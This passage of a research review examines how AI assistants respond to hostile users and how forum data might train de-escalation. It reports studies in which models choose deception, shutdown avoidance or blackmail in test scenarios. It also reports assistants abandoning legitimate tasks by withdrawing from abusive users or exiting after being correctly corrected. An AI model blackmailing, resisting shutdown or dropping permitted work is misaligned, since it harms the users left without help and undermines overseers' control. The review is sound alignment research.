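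This worked much better than filtering. In the billion-parameter model, the share of openings that led to a toxic continuation fell from 59% to 6.5%, or to 10% when the opening was itself toxic. The model lost some fluency, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 51% to 46%. When the researchers instead applied the method to already pretrained models, toxicity still fell several-fold and fluency hardly changed.

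One of Coalson and colleagues' tests suggests that the model kept some ability to write hostile text, even though it seldom used it. When they pushed the model backwards along its own toxicity direction, it gave a toxic continuation for practically every opening. They nevertheless conclude that the model avoids toxic concepts entirely.

When a forum thread contains an insult such as "you idiot", IF-Guide penalises the model for predicting it but leaves it in the text the model reads when predicting the next comment. The researchers didn't test this, but in principle the model could learn how a calm helper answers an insult without learning to write one. If a filter or a moderator deletes the insult, that advantage is lost because the model can't see what the helper was answering.

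Rewriting hostile text has the same drawback as deleting it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that finds toxic passages in training text and rewrites them while keeping their meaning. The method cut the probability of toxic output from GPT2-XL, an old model, from 0.42 to 0.18. But if "Did you even read my post, you idiot?" becomes "Could you read my post again?", the calm answer that follows is no longer an example of staying calm under attack.

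Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, went further and turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant acknowledges a harmful request without judging the user, declines, briefly explains why, and offers an alternative where possible. With these dialogues, filtering, rewriting and warning tags combined, attempts to get harmful output succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. The assistant refuses in a manner close to what developers want when it sets a boundary. But the user in these dialogues wants something harmful, while the owner of the lost photographs wants legitimate help and is being rude about it.

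### Adding examples of good behaviour

Supplying good examples may matter more for good conduct than removing bad ones. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with text about AI systems. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The documents they added were synthetic news articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1% of the training text. They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of invented situations. One action was "misaligned", such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

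| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions matched to the added documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples to unfiltered text helped much more. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad action and decides against it. The difference persisted after later training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered text alone.

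Tice and colleagues' result doesn't establish that a model would carry over behavior from forum threads to its own conduct. The documents in their study describe how AI systems behave, so a model that later plays the part of an AI assistant can apply them directly to itself. A thread about a backup script instead shows how one person treated another. The result therefore may not support leaving the insults in and adding more threads in which someone answers them well.

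Results on larger models are mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, adding them between pretraining and later training. On questions like those Tice and colleagues had used, the documents still had the expected effect, though a smaller one. On more realistic chat tests, documents about good AI and documents about bad AI mostly led to similar scores, and both kinds did at least as well as no documents. When the model acted as an agent, scores did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may simply make the subject of good behaviour more prominent for the model.

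Anthropic had more success training models on texts about Claude's constitution and stories of AI systems behaving admirably (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). In a test scenario designed to tempt models into blackmail, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The same researchers also found that training on examples in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced misbehaviour on similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Forum text may therefore work poorly as demonstrations, because a helper who stays calm when insulted seldom explains why.

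*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, with models of up to 110 billion parameters. The models had to assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. The researchers first trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice later conflicted with the cheapest one, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put price first cut this rate to 13%.

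That model could still recite the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. An assistant might likewise describe de-escalation well when asked but not practise it. The result also suggests that a few popular but unkind answers in fine-tuning could undo good habits from pretraining, though nobody has tested this with forum text.

### From wording to conduct

Only two of these studies tested forum posts directly, and the second is closer to the home-server case than the 4chan experiment is. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 ChangeMyView posts and replies, choosing replies that were both persuasive and toxic. The helper's first answer about the backup script is a mild example of such text.

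The researchers wanted the model to learn the persuasion without the abuse. They added an instruction to each post during training, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response", and left it out when they tested the model. The idea is that the instruction accounts for the rudeness, so the model is less likely to become rude by default. Harsher instructions worked better, and four of the five they tried led to lower harassment scores than the comparison method, which trained the model without such an instruction and added a safety instruction only at test time.

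Persuasiveness also rose slightly, although the language model that judged it may simply rate polite replies as more persuasive. There are signs that the protection weakens with longer training. When the researchers tried the technique on Reddit data without the toxic replies, the model became worse at following instructions.

This is fairly good evidence that a developer can train a model on rude but informative forum replies without passing on all of the rudeness. It isn't evidence of how the model responds to an insult, because every reply was to an opening post that only stated an opinion.

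The 4chan experiment used forum posts only as a bulk source of toxic language. It scored single continuations and didn't separate attacks from the replies to them. Coalson and colleagues trained on general web pages, Sam and colleagues mainly measured compliance with harmful requests, and the studies of AI documents measured choices in invented dilemmas. Their results suggest what might happen with forum threads, but these studies didn't test it.

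Even a perfect toxicity score would be a poor measure of de-escalation. The reply "As I said, this is explained in the manual" would probably score as harmless, and so would a grovelling apology for a correct answer. To distinguish these from a good reply, a test has to follow the conversation for several turns and check whether the user calmed down and the script got fixed.

A direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same threads, with the insults removed for one of them, give both the same later training, and have angry people talk to them. A small version is feasible, since each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. But a one-billion-parameter model may be too weak to help anyone with a backup script, even if it stays calm.

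## How do today's assistants respond when a user turns hostile?

Nobody has run that comparison, but researchers have begun sending abuse to finished assistants and recording the replies. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the home-server case. It used a scripted user who opens with a neutral request, then sends four more messages that escalate from frustration to an insult, then personal abuse, and finally sustained abuse. The task stays harmless throughout.

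There were eight scripts, two each for coding, factual questions, planning and writing, all in both English and Chinese. The researchers ran each version three times on eight model configurations, which gave 48 conversations per model. They used the models' APIs in July 2026 and added no system prompt. Three other language models then labelled every reply, and the majority decided. The labels cover five things:

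- **Hard withdrawal:** the assistant writes, without conditions, that it won't continue, and offers no way to resume.
- **Soft withdrawal:** any other step back, such as a pause.
- **Availability:** the assistant explicitly offers further help.
- **Task work:** the reply contains actual code, editing, explanation, planning or facts.
- **Boundary setting:** the assistant responds to the user's tone or treatment of it.

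A reply can have more than one of these labels, but not both kinds of withdrawal. For example, "I can help, but I will not engage with insults" counts as setting a boundary and signaling availability, but not as task work. The table shows how many of each model's 48 replies to the fifth and most abusive message received each label.

| Model | Hard withdrawal | Soft withdrawal | Available | Task work | Boundary |
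|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up on half of its users, typically with a line such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." Claude Fable 5 never gave up and offered further help in all 48 final replies, but only seven of them contained any work on the task. For the owner of the lost photographs, an offer of later help is better than none, but the script is still emptying the folder.

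Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 came closest to the conduct described in the developers' documents. Based on the counts, at least 32 of Grok's replies and 26 of GPT-5.5's must have both done some work and set a boundary, so an assistant can clearly do both. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's published guidance, which generally discourages ending conversations before the user has finished.

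A user who snapped once would probably not have triggered a hard withdrawal from any of these models. None withdrew that way after any of the first three messages, the third of which contained the insult. There were four hard withdrawals after the fourth message and 62 after the fifth. The scripts continued even after an assistant declared the conversation over, and three of the four assistants that had done so after the fourth message did not repeat it after the fifth. In a smaller comparison using the same tasks, hard withdrawal occurred in 1 of 64 final replies to a user who stayed frustrated but never insulted the assistant, and in 11 of 96 final replies to the abusive user. The wording differed in other ways too, so the insults may not explain the whole gap.

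The automated labels are more reliable for hard withdrawal, where they agreed well with human coders (F1 of 0.84), than for soft withdrawal (0.64 to 0.68). The judges saw only one message and one reply at a time, which makes task work hard to recognise when the task appeared several messages earlier. The results may not apply to the consumer apps, since Anthropic, for instance, gives Claude a system prompt in its apps that API users don't get.

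The bigger limitation is that the study measures withdrawal, not calming. Guey and colleagues deliberately left apology, empathy and de-escalation out of their coding. Their scripted user also sends the same next message whatever the assistant writes, so no reply could have had a calming effect.

Some chatbots stay available to hostile users without setting a boundary. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, reports that the bots "play along" with about 45% of users' harassing messages.

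### What tends to follow an apology

Records of real conversations show what users wrote after different replies. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports friction, which includes misunderstandings and failed attempts, in about half of 250,000 conversations. Hostility is much rarer. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations with 25 models and estimated that users mistreated the assistant in 0.9% of their messages. That figure includes attempts to bully a model out of its rules. These conversations date from 2023 and come largely from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, where many people had come to provoke the models.

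Zeng and colleagues used a list of text patterns to find hostile messages from users. These messages followed 3.16% of assistant turns that contained an apology and 1.66% of turns without one. Hostility was more common after apologies in 20 of the 23 models they could test separately.

With several other features of the conversation held constant, the odds of user hostility were 1.56 times as high after an assistant apologised. Users who are already hostile tend to stay hostile, and the ratio fell to 1.25 once the researchers also accounted for whether the user's previous message had been hostile. This does not show that apologies annoy people, because an assistant often apologises when it has just made a mistake or turned down a request, and either could anger the user by itself.

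The pattern list inflates the link a little because it counts "stop apologizing" as hostile, and people seldom write that unless somebody has just apologised. This can't be the whole explanation, because the link got stronger when Zeng and colleagues dropped the category containing that phrase. The link also appeared when they used labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier instead. However, most of what remained after they dropped the noisiest categories was jailbreak attempts and sexual demands, with relatively few insults. Some of these "hostile" users may have been trying again after a refusal, although the link also held in conversations with no jailbreak attempts.

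The content of an apology may matter more than the word "sorry". In a sample of 60 replies flagged as apologies, 53 were actual apologies, and 30 of those offered no substantive answer. Zeng and colleagues suspect that assistants learn to apologise to appease users instead of fixing the problem. They advise improving the answer rather than apologising again. That is sensible, but the sample is too small to show whether empty apologies draw more hostility than those that come with help. Willison recorded an instruction from Anthropic that Claude need not apologise to insulting users, which fits this advice as long as Claude still admits real mistakes.

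Across models, the relationship runs the other way. Models that apologised more received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47 across 24 models. An invented pair of assistants shows how both findings can hold:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that contain an apology | 10% | 2% |
| Hostility after an apology | 2% | 6% |
| Hostility after any other reply | 1% | 3% |
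| Hostility overall | 1.1% | 3.1% |

Users of either assistant are twice as likely to be hostile after it apologises. Yet assistant A apologises five times as often as assistant B and gets about a third as much hostility. Perhaps A is better at its job, and the training that made it better also made it more polite. Making B apologise more would not give it A's users or competence.

Most of the differences between models reflect who uses them. The share of conversations with harassment ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. Zeng and colleagues looked separately at each user's first message, which the model can't have provoked because it hasn't written anything yet. Harassment in first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, while harassment after a reply ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. Many people evidently arrived with a hostile or explicit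 prompt ready and used it on some models far more than others. Even when repeated prompts were excluded, rates varied more for first messages than for messages after a reply.

In Zeng and colleagues' data, a model's apology rate had almost no correlation (0.05) with hostility in first messages. This gives little support to their further suggestion that apologetic models attract calmer users. It fits better with the idea that these models frustrate people less once the conversation has started.

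Frustration seems to build up as conversations go on. In conversations with at least 12 user messages, the share of user messages containing swearing, insults or threats rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. The records don't show whether those users' problems were still unsolved by then, though that would be a natural reason for them to get angrier.

### Can a prompt make an assistant more calming?

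Researchers have to vary the replies to find out whether a different one would have calmed the same person. Sun, Xu and Li (2026) did this with simulated people in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints*. They wrote a system prompt based on Nonviolent Communication, a method for handling conflict in which people describe what happened without judging it, acknowledge feelings, identify needs and make requests without pressure. Among other things, they instructed the assistant to acknowledge feelings without endorsing blame, avoid guessing at anyone's motives, and ask about missing details before giving advice.

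Three small assistants each talked with upset users, both with this prompt and with an ordinary one. Another language model played the user for five turns, in one of 500 scenarios about work, family, relationships or neighbours. A judge model then scored how the user's mood had changed, from −2 (much more hostile) to +2 (much calmer or working on a solution). Each cell gives the average score with the ordinary prompt, then the average with the Nonviolent Communication prompt.

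| Assistant | Low-resistance user | Medium-resistance user | High-resistance user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 → 1.11 | 0.50 → 0.66 | −0.53 → −0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.05 → 1.23 | 0.20 → 0.39 | −0.69 → −0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.19 → 1.35 | 0.75 → 0.86 | −1.15 → −0.93 |

The prompt helped in all nine combinations, but by only 0.08 to 0.22 points. The most resistant users still ended up angrier on average, although the share who escalated fell by seven or eight percentage points. Scores from a second judge model also improved in every combination.

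The three simulated users differ in resistance because a different language model plays each one. For a given assistant, replacing the low-resistance user with the high-resistance one lowers the score by at least 1.4 points, several times the effect of the assistant's prompt. Nobody has checked which of the three models behaves most like a real angry person.

The judge may also reward the right vocabulary. In the paper's worked example, a manager is angry about an employee's late project. The conversation that scored +2 ends with the manager promising to be non-confrontational but still worrying about how to make the employee "understand the consequences". Sun and colleagues say the manager threatened "consequences" in the conversation with the ordinary prompt, but in the shortened transcripts they print, the word appears only in the conversation that scored +2.

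The experiment does not isolate the effect of Nonviolent Communication either, because the prompt also includes the explicit goal of reducing escalation. A single sentence stating that goal might have worked equally well. The simulated users were complaining about other people and were not angry at the assistant over an answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about the home-server case.

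In *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), human participants were instructed to ask GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company in trouble and then to improve it, while expressing anger, blame, praise or no emotion. Raters scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The average was 2.84 for a neutral tone, 3.53 for anger and 3.70 for praise. Blame scored 3.32, which was not significantly different from neutral. Anger didn't stop this model from doing the task, at least over two rounds of mild hostility.

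Studies disagree about whether rude prompts make assistants more or less accurate. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that rude wording improved answers to multiple-choice questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a different paper with the same main title, found that the effect varied by model.

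### When the assistant can close the chat

An assistant that writes "I will leave the conversation here" will normally still answer the next message. Some companies have let their models end the chat. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing Chat had instructions to stop when a conversation became confrontational or tense, and that users complained it did so too often.

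Anthropic introduced a narrower version in August 2025, described in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025). The two models may close a chat in the company's apps only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or when the user asks them to. They should not do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The feature is closer to locking a thread than to banning a member, because the user can start a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

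Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end abusive conversations mostly in case models have welfare that abuse could harm, rather than to calm the user. The company considers it highly uncertain whether models have welfare. An article in Lawfare objects that if each conversation is a separate being, the feature lets Claude end its own life.

Ensign and colleagues replayed real conversations to three open models and gave them several ways to leave. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. The researchers put the realistic range at 0.06% to 7%, after allowing for false alarms and for other models having written the earlier replies. Some exits followed abuse, but one model also left after users had correctly pointed out its mistakes. Leaving then would fail an angry user who has good reason to be annoyed and still needs the right answer.

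Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* that an assistant's engagement should depend on the user's behaviour. They propose three responses: distancing (a cooler tone or more basic help), disengaging (refusing requests) and discouraging (asking the user to reflect). They recommend generally starting with the milder ones and escalating only if the behaviour is serious or persistent. Their main worry about abuse is that an assistant that tolerates it may teach users to treat other people abusively.

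There is a little evidence that people who are harsh with an assistant are then harsher with other people. In a study by Bernays and colleagues, participants had a session with GPT-4o and then wrote an email to a subordinate who had admitted a mistake. Those who had blamed the model wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it. The researchers don't report such a difference between the blame group and the neutral group, so praise may have made people kinder rather than blame making them harsher.

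Lange and colleagues present their case as a moral argument and call for experiments on when such responses should apply. The weak point is "more basic help", because a less complete answer about the backup script could cause the owner of the lost photographs to lose more files, whereas a cooler tone would do no harm.

### One user and no audience

Much of the advice from forums depends on who is giving it. A member, a moderator and an assistant have different options and duties when they receive the same insult.

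| | Forum member | Moderator | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the reply | Everyone in the thread | Everyone, unless it is private | Usually one user |
| Leaving | Easy, and someone else may help | Possible if there are other moderators | Leaves the user without help |
| Sanctions | Votes and reports | Removals, locks and bans | Usually none; in some products, ending the chat |
| Main duty | None | Keeping the forum usable | Finishing the user's task |

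The habit of waiting before treating a tense moment as a fight should transfer well, because it doesn't depend on having an audience or power over the other person. The volunteers who read ChangeMyView threads held back more often than the forecasting model, and many tense moments passed. Foote and colleagues also cite research on Reddit in which over two thirds of accounts that posted extremely toxic comments did so only occasionally, so one insult is weak evidence that a user came to fight.

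The lesson about avoiding the first provocation should apply to assistants too. An assistant can give the correct file paths without the remark about page one of the manual. The Wikipedia research can't prove that this prevents insults, but the user loses nothing when the assistant omits the remark.

Moderators' private conversations are probably the closest human equivalent of an assistant's work. Foote and colleagues cite evidence that people confide more in a chatbot because they are less afraid of being judged, which could make it easier for them to back down. Their own chatbots had no detectable effect on later behaviour, but an assistant has the more modest goal of getting through the current task.

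Findings about rule reminders on forums apply only partly to assistants. When moderators pinned the rules on r/science, everyone knew the moderators could remove comments. An assistant that asks a user to leave out the name-calling usually has no such power. Guey and colleagues showed that models write such requests, but did not show that users respond to them.

A rebuke that would reassure onlookers on a forum loses most of its purpose in a private chat, where there are none. A forum member can sensibly step away from an abusive stranger, because they have no obligation to help and someone else can answer the question. When an assistant does the same, the task is left undone, even if the assistant politely offers to resume.

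Claude Fable 5's soft withdrawals look a lot like that forum habit, but no study here traces an assistant's conduct to forum text. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a reason to be careful about assuming such a link. They may well share much of their pretraining text, yet GPT-5.5 did some work in 38 of its 48 final replies and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 12. Later training could easily explain that difference, as could hidden instructions or safety filters, whose effects Guey and colleagues could not separate from those of the model itself.

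## How can forum records be turned into training examples of de-escalation?

Later training can change how an assistant answers an insult, whatever it learned from forum text, but that training needs examples. Forum records contain many insults and some good replies, but nobody has marked which replies calmed anyone down. Developers could build these examples in four ways.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
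|---|---|---|
| Select replies by what happened next | Threads that still contain the insult and whatever followed the reply | Tension often falls whatever anyone writes |
| Collect skilled moderators' replies | Moderators willing to share their work | There are few examples, and many have nothing to do with insults |
| Generate discussions with models | Models that can play hostile people | Simulated people may not react as real ones do |
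| Write principles for a model to apply | Sound principles and a capable model | A reply can follow the principles without calming anyone |

### Selecting replies by what happened next

A developer can select replies by outcome, using the derailment forecast as a measure of tension. Suppose two askers on the home-server forum have just snapped at their helpers, and the forecast for both threads is 0.70. The first helper writes, "Swap the two paths and try it on an empty folder first." After the asker answers, the forecast falls to 0.45. The second helper writes, "I did read your post. Swap the two paths." After that asker answers, the forecast rises to 0.80. The developer compares the changes, −0.25 and +0.10, and marks the first reply as preferred.

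The developer has to wait for the asker's next comment before taking the second measurement, because the forecaster's input includes the helper's reply, and soothing words there could lower the estimate while the asker is still furious. Some askers never come back, so their threads have no second measurement.

The two replies aren't yet a proper preference pair either, because they answer different people in different threads. One solution is to train a scoring model on each thread together with its reply. Another is to find threads in which two members answered the same insult, but the asker may have read both replies, which would make it unclear which one helped.

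A bigger problem is that the first thread might have calmed down anyway. After an unusually high measurement, the next one tends to be closer to the average, an effect known as regression to the mean. If estimates vary about equally at both points, the expected next estimate is

*m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

where *x* is the current estimate, *m* the average and *r* the correlation between one estimate and the next. With an average of 0.40 and a correlation of 0.5, a thread at 0.70 should fall to 0.55 even if the helper's reply makes no difference. On ChangeMyView, the estimate did fall by the next comment after 61% of the forecaster's alerts.

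Starting both threads at 0.70 cancels out this average fall, but it doesn't cancel out luck. One thread may be at 0.70 because the forecaster misread a joke, and the other because two people really are about to fight. Suppose that the next estimates scatter around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Two equally good replies would then end up at least 0.35 apart, as in the example, about one time in ten. A developer who searched 10,000 such pairs for clear differences would find about 1,000 that meant nothing. (The figures are invented, but any noisy forecast has this problem.)

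The label would also reward a helper who calmed the asker by wrongly taking back the correct answer.

*Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (Hong, Blanco and colleagues, 2024) tested selection by outcome on Reddit. The researchers collected replies that argued against hateful comments in 39 subreddits and trained classifiers on what happened after each reply, including one that predicts how uncivil the rest of the thread will be. They then tried several ways of getting Llama 2, an open model from 2023, to write replies with good predicted outcomes. Two graduate assistants also judged 50 replies from each of three methods.

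| Source of the replies | Classifier predicts a civil thread | People judge the reply effective |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | Not judged |
| Prompt that asks for a civil outcome | 54% | Not judged |
| Same prompt, classifier picks the best of ten | 86% | 54% |
| Fine-tuned on replies that civil threads had followed | 18% | Not judged |
| Fine-tuned on CONAN, a collection of expert-written replies extended by models | 23% | 80% |
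| Trained with the classifier's verdict as a reward | 77% | 72% |

Fine-tuning on replies that were followed by civil threads is the closest of these to the home-server example, and it did slightly worse than a plain prompt. That would make sense if many of those threads had been civil by chance. Hong and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They could have fine-tuned a second model on replies that were followed by uncivil threads and checked whether it scored lower.

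The two highest scores in the middle column are weaker evidence than they look, because the classifier that graded the replies had also picked or rewarded them. The human judges' ratings differed sharply from the classifier's for the model trained on experts' replies. *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) describes training another model with the same kind of reward, so a flaw in the classifier can spread from one model to the next.

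One of the rewards Hong and colleagues used suits assistants well. A reply earned two points if their second classifier predicted that the hateful commenter would return without hate, one if it predicted silence, and none if it predicted more hate. A reward based only on the absence of hostility would score silence as highly as a peaceful return.

### Separating a good reply from a lucky one

The ideal comparison keeps the conversation the same and changes only the reply. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, write the effect of one reply compared with another as

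E[*Y*(*H*, *a*) − *Y*(*H*, *a*′)]

where *H* is the conversation so far, *a* and *a*′ are the two replies, *Y* is the outcome and E means the average. Each real thread shows what happened after only one of the replies, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened after the other.

One way to do this is to compare the first home-server thread with, say, 50 matched threads instead of a single one. The developer picks threads from the same community with a similar insult, a similar history of estimates and an asker with a similar record. If the estimates for those threads fall to 0.55 on average, the reply gets credit for 0.10 of the fall rather than 0.25. Matching can't account for what the record leaves out, though, and Fresh and Shin warn that a person's beliefs and engagement can change during a conversation without appearing in the text.

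*Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) shows how much such corrections can matter in crisis counselling. The study covered the first 80 text conversations of each of 4,861 volunteer counsellors. People who wrote in gave better ratings to conversations in which the counsellor used more positive language. But someone who is easy to help may make the counsellor sound cheerful and also leave a good rating.

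The researchers therefore measured each counsellor's habits in the even-numbered conversations and the results in the odd-numbered ones. They also compared only counsellors working the same shift, because the service assigned people to counsellors at random within a shift. They concluded that the apparent benefit of positive language was largely due to circumstances. Writing longer messages and echoing the other person's words still looked like promising ways to improve ratings.

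A developer could use the first correction by measuring how each prolific helper writes in half of their threads and how askers respond in the other half. This would identify helpers worth learning from, which is safer than relying on the outcome of any single reply. The second correction doesn't transfer, because forum helpers choose which threads to answer and may avoid the worst ones.

A human reader can catch different errors, such as when the forecaster misclassified a joke or a helper calmed the asker by withdrawing a correct answer. Knowing how the thread ended may bias the reader, so the developer should first show the thread only up to the reply, record the reader's judgement, and then show the rest.

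Randomised trials are the most direct way to separate a reply's effect from luck. An assistant's developer can ask users to take part and, when one of them turns hostile, choose at random between two replies. Detecting a small difference requires many users. If 50% of hostile users settle down after one reply and 55% after the other, a trial needs about 1,600 hostile users per reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

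Even then, the trial shows which reply worked better but not why. If the winning reply was both gentler and shorter, either quality could be responsible. Randomising an assistant's manner for a whole conversation adds another problem. Fresh and Shin give the example of a therapist and an internet troll who both talk to a chatbot told to be rude. The therapist steers the conversation back to civility and the troll makes it worse, so the same instruction leads to two very different conversations. The trial can measure the average effect of the instruction, but not how a rude conversation affects people.

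### Learning from skilled moderators

Developers could use good moderators' replies as examples instead of inferring from outcomes what to write. In *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!*, Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues (2025) used comments from Regulation Room, a site where trained moderators helped members of the public discuss proposed US federal rules. The site's data contains about 3,000 comments, and moderators had answered roughly a quarter of them.

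The researchers turned the moderators' guidelines into instructions for Llama 3, a family of open models. Annotators then rated 400 replies, with five people rating each one. Professionals wrote 100 of the replies, and the model wrote another 100 to the same comments. The other 200 were the model's replies to comments that no professional had answered. On the shared comments, the professionals' replies averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's averaged 0.80.

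The model's replies were over a third longer, which may have made them seem more thorough. Ratings of the professionals' replies also depended more on whether the reply addressed a problem in the comment (a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.57 for the model's). Annotators who saw both replies side by side preferred the professional's in 43% of cases and the model's in 41%. Jundi and colleagues report this as a statistically significant preference for the professionals, but a two-point difference on 100 pairs is better read as a tie. They had also excluded an annotator who chose the model's reply 98 times out of 100. Including that person would have put the model ahead.

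The researchers then fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3 on 340 of the professionals' comments. Annotators preferred the original model in 49.7% of comparisons and the fine-tuned one in 15.7%. 340 examples may be too few, so this result doesn't show that the professionals' comments are poor training data. LIMA's training set was also small, at 1,000 examples, but it covered many kinds of question.

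A more basic limitation of this dataset for de-escalation is that it excludes every comment in which a moderator dealt with bad behaviour, because the researchers were studying how moderators improve discussions that are already civil. The remaining examples show how to ask a good question, but they seldom show how to respond to an insult.

One comment that stayed in the data comes close to de-escalation. In a discussion of peanuts on planes, someone dismissed most food allergies as imagined by anxious parents. The moderator replied that any data on how common or severe peanut allergies are would be useful to the Department of Transportation. Annotators gave this reply the lowest score of any professional comment, with poor marks for curiosity and encouragement, so a developer who kept only highly rated comments would discard it. But it seems quite good as de-escalation, because it ignores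 the sneer and gives the person something useful to do.

### Having models write the discussions

Generating discussions gives a developer as many examples as needed, with no comments missing. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) describes 720 discussions generated with six open models, and another 1,080 generated to test parts of the design. In each discussion, one model played all the participants and, in most cases, a facilitator meant to keep the conversation constructive. Each participant had a 30% chance of being a troll. A discussion cost about three cents to generate, compared with an estimated $9.31 with human participants.

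Even with trolls present, the models playing the other participants stayed polite until the researchers instructed them to react to toxic comments. Only one of the six models, the smaller version of Llama, produced discussions that became more toxic over time. A different model came closest to the variety of human discussions, so no single model simulated both escalation and variety well.

Tsirmpas and colleagues told the facilitators to step in only when necessary, but the facilitators intervened at nearly every opportunity, whichever strategy they had been given. An assistant trained on these discussions might learn to comment on a user's tone in every reply. The researchers suggest filtering out discussions with constant interventions before fine-tuning, which would leave much less data.

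Average toxicity was 0.184 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1 without a facilitator, and 0.03 to 0.04 lower with one. Giving the facilitator detailed guidelines, rather than a basic instruction to keep things civil, didn't significantly change the addressed participant's next message, which is the one that matters for an assistant. The participants were models instructed to be provoked, so their reactions are weak evidence about people.

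For an earlier dataset, *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 play someone who writes unethical or offensive things, while paid crowdworkers wrote the replies. They did this because no large collection of such conversations between people existed, and because writing abuse could have harmed the workers. The dataset contains 58,137 dialogues with 331,362 messages.

For each reply, a worker picked or wrote a "rule of thumb", such as "You should look out for others", and wrote a message based on it. The instructions encouraged workers to ask questions first, show empathy and suggest a better course of action. Three other workers checked every dialogue for incoherent or harsh messages, and 13.9% of the dialogues had to be redone after the first check.

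The difficult speaker usually describes doing something wrong, such as planning not to get treatment for a sick child. That calls for tactful disagreement, as in *Safety Pretraining*, rather than patience with an angry person who needs help. In some of the dialogues, the speaker calms down and admits fault, but GPT-3 generated the speaker's lines, so this doesn't show that the reply would work on a person.

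In *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, Cho, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested five moderator bots with real people. They took 20 heated exchanges from Reddit and asked participants to play the person being moderated. Each participant exchanged three messages with one of the bots and then rated it, which gave about 36 ratings per bot. Other people later read and rated the finished conversations. The table shows average scores from 0 to 4 for the best bot, GPT-4 with a prompt based on Socratic questioning, and for Cosmo-XL, a model whose training data included ProsocialDialog.

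| Quality | GPT-4, rated by participants | GPT-4, rated by observers | Cosmo-XL, rated by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave specific feedback | 3.24 | 3.48 | 0.84 |
| Was fair | 3.30 | 3.14 | 0.61 |
| Made the user more cooperative | 2.62 | 1.89 | 0.82 |
| Made the user more respectful | 2.46 | 1.78 | 0.87 |

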